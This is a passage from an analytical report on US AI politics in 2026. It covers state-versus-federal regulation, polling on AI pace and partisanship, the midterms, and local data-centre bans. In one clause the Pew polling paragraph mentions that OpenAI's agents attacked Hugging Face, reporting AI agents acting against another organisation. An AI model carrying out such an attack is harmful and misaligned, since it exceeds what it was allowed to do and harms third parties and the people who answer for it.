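But the Chinese rules apply to every generative AI service offered to the public, whereas a developer that ignores Trump's order loses only federal business and can still legally sell Americans a chatbot that praises Karl Marx or DEI. Chinese officials also assess a service before the public can use it. They forbid some statements as politically harmful even if they are true. Neither American rule openly does that, although the Justice Department claims that laws like Colorado's force models to produce false results.

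Americans can also challenge their rules. xAI sued Colorado, and the legislature weakened the Act before it took effect. Trump's successor can revoke his order, and Vought's instructions will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. In China, the reversal test means little in practice, because the Communist Party's opponents can't win an election and take over the regulator.

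### The effect on agreement about catastrophic risk

These disputes have probably made agreement on catastrophic risk a little harder, though the evidence is indirect. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cited Colorado's Act as an example of a law that might force models to give false answers. But the order targeted state AI regulation generally, so a dispute over discrimination helped to justify federal pressure on unrelated safety laws.

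The conflict has also affected tools that both sides could use. The administration's 2025 AI plan recommended removing references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risks, which Colorado's Act had cited as a standard for companies to follow. In March 2026 the draft purchasing clause combined the rule against "woke" models with broader rights for agencies to use AI as they wished. MeriTalk reported that the draft came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had argued that today's AI couldn't safely do some of what the military wanted. A company that objected to the clause on safety grounds could easily have appeared to be defending DEI.

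The FRONTIER Act still attracted sponsors from both parties during these arguments. Broadband Breakfast notes that it would preserve generally applicable state laws, so states could police discrimination without Republicans in Congress having to vote for such rules. Trump's disbelief in catastrophe and Johnson's fear of China would have divided Congress even if Colorado had never passed its law.

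Legislators who want agreement on catastrophic risk therefore have a practical reason to address discrimination and political bias in separate bills. This may delay help for people rejected by biased software, who in Colorado have already lost the protection promised in the 2024 Act.

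## What American voters want and how party shapes it

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but very few want to stop it. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call for restraint, though polls differ widely on the size of the gap.

### Slower, but not stopped

Two national polls in September 2026 came soon after Amodei asked for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News on September 16–18. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, but many more wanted to slow it down. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Their views didn't closely follow party.

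A week later the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, with Democrats more likely to think so (76%) than Republicans (54%). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

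The main results of these polls are compatible. AP-NORC asked people to judge the present pace of AI, while CBS reported whether they wanted to stop or slow it, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to end it. It's harder to explain why only AP-NORC found a large gap between the parties. Saying that AI is moving too fast is partly a criticism of how the country is handling it, and 67% of adults disapprove of Trump's performance on AI. Democrats may be more willing than Republicans to make that criticism, even if the two groups want similar policies.

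Wording also affects how much support a pause gets. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for one, found that just under two-thirds of adults would support an immediate pause in advanced AI development until someone proved it safe. This sounds very different from the CBS result, but such a pause would end once safety was proven and would apply only to advanced AI, whereas stopping AI completely would also take away the chatbots people already use.

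Support usually falls as a measure gets stricter. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults about AI that could feel things such as pleasure or pain. Two-thirds agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% supported a ban and 41% opposed one. The 582 AI researchers in the same survey were more doubtful about both immediate regulation and a ban.

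In two polls that asked voters to choose between caution and competition, most chose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters can easily agree with "careful" development because it doesn't commit them to a delay. Change Research asked a more demanding question in April 2026. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) reports that most voters would choose stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, though Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters.

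So the public clearly supports caution, even if it has drawbacks, but that doesn't mean it supports any particular bill. A voter who wants stricter rules might be thinking of Amodei's 60-day wait, the Sanders-Casar ban, or better protection for children who use chatbots.

### Whether the parties are moving apart

In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). That five-point gap compares with 22 points in the AP-NORC poll four months later. The change is probably too large to be sampling error, and the timing suggests that Trump may have contributed to it by calling the warnings of catastrophe a hoax between the two polls.

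But AP-NORC recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, while YouGov uses volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. YouGov also found little difference between the parties in its September poll for CBS, after Trump had rejected a slowdown. The gap may therefore be due as much to the choice of pollster as to anything Trump said. To settle the matter, one pollster would have to ask the same question before and after September and publish the answers by party.

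Americans were about as worried about AI overall in June 2026 as they were in the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and was 52% again in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But people have become more pessimistic about work. In June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

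Republican and Democratic voters also agree on more than their leaders do. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment.

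The risks that divide people most are the ones that resemble older political arguments. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, most people in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. On other risks they differed more:

| Share who see a high risk of… | Democrats | Republicans |
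|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 55% |
| Human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| More economic inequality | 66% | 36% |

The parties disagreed about economic inequality long before AI became a public concern, so the 30-point gap between them on that issue is hardly surprising. The gap over extinction is more interesting because neither party had a traditional position on it.

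Only a third of all adults in that poll saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's poll, 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and half disagreed. Many people who think AI is moving too fast must therefore have other reasons, such as worry about jobs.

Voters also disagree about working with other countries on AI regulation, which any treaty would require. In May 2026, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently, according to Fox News (2026). A senator could therefore expect more opposition from Republican voters to a treaty with China than to safety audits at home.

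### What left-right views explain

Republicans are usually warier than Democrats of regulating business, though the parties seem to differ less over AI. In November 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked 2,257 likely voters which of two dangers of regulation worried them more, both for business in general and for AI. The group's *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows the parties at least 34 points apart on business in general and no more than nine points apart on AI. A campaign group chooses its questions carefully, but the same people answered both, so the contrast is hard to dismiss.

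Lundgren and Tallberg's (2026) survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is consistent with this. It covered 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany. The researchers showed each person pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Every proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

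People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The proposals' other two features each made about a quarter as much difference. Left-wing and right-wing respondents chose similarly. Seeing AI as risky helped to predict how strongly people agreed that AI needs regulation, but ideology didn't.

The study could have missed a political divide in two ways. Americans made up only 14% of the sample, and "left" and "right" mean different things in Beijing and Texas, so averaging across countries could hide an American divide. The analysis of general support for regulation also compared people who saw similar levels of risk, which would hide a divide if conservatives support regulation less because they see less risk. The second problem doesn't affect the choices between proposals, where the researchers compared left and right directly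 and still found no difference.

Ideology plays a larger role in German data. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, which maps which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on their opinion of the EU's planned rules. Politics mattered most among people who saw AI mainly as a risk. This is plausible, since people who see only opportunities have little reason to ask whether the state should step in.

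But the German researchers measured politics by which party people intended to vote for, while Lundgren and Tallberg used left-right ideology. Voting intention also reflects party loyalty, so both studies could be right if loyalty affects views on AI regulation more than ideology does. The German interviews also took place when most people had known about ChatGPT for only a few months.

### Following the party

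The effect of party loyalty is hard to measure in ordinary polls, because people may choose a party that already agrees with them. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by randomly varying what they tell people about a party's position. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare plan and told them which party supported it. The students mostly followed their party, even when the plan contradicted their ideology, and denied that the party had influenced them.

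Trump had taken both sides of several issues, so researchers could run a similar test with real positions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics.

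However, John Bullock found in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that when people received plenty of information about a policy, it usually affected their opinions at least as much as the party cue did. None of these experiments was about AI. Party cues might matter more for AI because it is a newer subject and fewer people have settled opinions, or less because many people (39% of adults, according to AP-NORC) trust neither party on it.

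Data centres offer a rough test of party influence, because Trump has promoted them enthusiastically. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats opposed one in their own community. An August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), found opposition at 52% among Republicans again and 76% among Democrats. Different pollsters ran the surveys, so the rise among Democrats may not be real. But if party cues moved anyone that summer, they probably moved Democrats, whose candidates were campaigning against data centres. Republicans may have discounted Trump's advice because they were thinking about their own electricity bills.

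To measure how much the race argument persuades people, a pollster would ask half the sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without it. Fox News and Change Research reported only what voters chose when the question mentioned China, so their results don't show how much the argument persuaded them.

Voters' interest in the race is moderate. In June 2026, 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Trump claimed in September that America was leading, but Pew found that even among Republicans and people who lean towards the party, only 17% thought so.

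### Kahan's account of group identity and risk

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School has a more general explanation, which he calls cultural cognition, for why people with different politics disagree about dangers. People who value free enterprise and traditional authority tend to doubt environmental risks, because acknowledging them would justify restrictions on business. People who value equality and collective action find the same risks easier to believe.

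Belonging to a group strengthens the effect. One person's opinion about climate change makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but a person can lose friends by holding the wrong one. So it can make sense for each person to believe what their group believes, even though the country suffers when everyone does. On this view, knowledge doesn't necessarily help, because clever people are better at finding reasons to agree with their friends.

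*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Kahan and three colleagues, tested this on 1,111 Americans. Each person interpreted a small table of numbers, described to some as results from a skin cream trial and to others as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did much better than others at interpreting the skin cream table. With the handgun table, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

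Another of Kahan's experiments is closer to AI. In 2009 he and his colleagues studied opinions about nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. People who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits divided according to their values, while those who received no information didn't. If AI follows that pattern, the present agreement between the parties could weaken as people learn more.

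The proposed remedy can also affect whether people believe in a problem. *Solution Aversion* (2014), by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, found that Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when they read about free-market solutions than when they read about regulation. Similarly, a Republican who first hears about dangerous AI from Bernie Sanders, alongside proposals for a ban and a new federal department, may be more likely to doubt the danger than one who first hears about it from a Republican with a kill-switch bill.

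Critics think experiments like the one about handguns prove less than they seem to. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that such studies often mistake the influence of earlier beliefs for loyalty. Someone who has read ten studies finding that handgun bans fail has good reason to doubt one table showing that a ban worked. That person may be mistaken about the ten studies, but isn't necessarily protecting an identity. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had earlier criticised the theory behind Kahan's work, arguing that broad values explain only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risk.

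The evidence on AI so far gives Kahan's account limited support. Democrats and Republicans differ about extinction, as he might expect. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no ideological divide over safety rules, and in their study people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. Americans have also heard far more about AI than they ever did about nanotechnology, and majorities of both parties still think AI is moving too fast.

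### The midterms and the industry's money

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and won the Senate 56 to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, according to Lau and colleagues. AI was only one of the reasons. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, in which most voters said inflation had been a hardship and disapproved of his tariffs and his decision to take military action against Iran.

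Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one. Other accounts of the same poll describe the question as covering AI and data centres together. If so, the results don't distinguish voters worried about superintelligence from those worried about data centres' water use. People can also call something a major factor when they would have voted the same way without it.

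The August survey came closer to linking data centres with votes. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic differences. But it is hard to tell from a single survey whether opposition to data centres changed people's votes or whether people turned against data centres because they already liked a candidate who criticised them.

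Candidates behaved as though the issue mattered. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made it central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio, calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. He then promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, but still lost. William Lawrence, whom Michigan elected to the House, was unusual in connecting local data centres with AI development more broadly. He campaigned against data centres and also wanted to pause AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

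The technology industry has spent heavily on political campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The companies are therefore also campaigning against each other, and a candidate backed by "AI money" may favour either light regulation or more safeguards.

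Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, the most any individual has given in one election cycle, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Not all of this should be counted as spending on AI, since Musk has many other political interests and had endorsed slowing AI development in September.

Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1. Even if that is an exaggeration, the side with more money lost almost everywhere, which suggests that advertising couldn't easily change voters' minds about a building near their homes. But the money wasn't necessarily wasted. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that some AI firms gave to both sides in Ohio, and a donor may care more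 about access to the winner than about who wins.

### What voters decided about data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require extra review of large industrial projects. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers.

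These measures varied widely. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres outright with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Maine had a 180-day moratorium. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many Midwestern limits applied only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity.

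Some measures didn't mention AI or even data centres. Earlier in the year, Port Washington, Wisconsin, where there had been a dispute over a data centre, voted 66% to 34% to require public approval for certain large tax incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). A resident who liked AI but disliked subsidies could have voted yes.

The reasons people give are mostly local too. When respondents in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, the most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life, including noise (15%), and higher utility costs (10%). Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites electricity costs, land use and local control. A campaigner in northern Florida said in a Capital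 B story, republished by Mother Jones, that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he canvassed.

People can have these concerns about a warehouse or a power station, and they can want powerful AI without wanting to live next to a data centre. Data centres also run ordinary services such as video streaming. So a vote against a data centre is weak evidence that voters want to slow AI.

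Opposition to data centres is still some evidence of how voters feel about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks the buildings stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. That could well be true of some voters, because a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, and someone with a broader complaint may use the vote to express it.

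### Would these limits slow AI down?

A 25-megawatt limit on a data centre would keep a leading AI company from training its best models there. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the site could run about 18,000 chips. They would need more than four years for a training run of 10^27 operations. The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, uses about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026). With similar chips, it could finish the same run in about six weeks.

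But a developer that can't build in Urbana can look elsewhere. The United States has more than 19,000 towns and cities, and about 40 of them passed these measures. Many of the others lack the land or power for a large site, so the restrictions matter more than that comparison suggests, especially in Ohio, which had about half of the measures. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review sees no fall in the underlying demand for data centres, and expects existing ones to gain value because they will face less new competition. The limits could therefore benefit companies that already own plenty of computing power, though voters passed them partly out of anger at those companies.

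If enough places refused data centers, a shortage of buildings for chips would eventually hold AI companies back. But a company short of computing power might first raise prices or slow its service to customers so that it could keep training its next frontier model. Local limits would then delay people's use of AI more than they delayed the dangerous abilities that worry safety researchers. They also don't require testing, audits or a wait before a company uses a new model in its research.

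Statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, has promised a moratorium on data-centre construction in Texas. In a state that large, it could delay new computing capacity much more than a handful of local bans. Companies might build abroad instead, which Trump has threatened to penalise.
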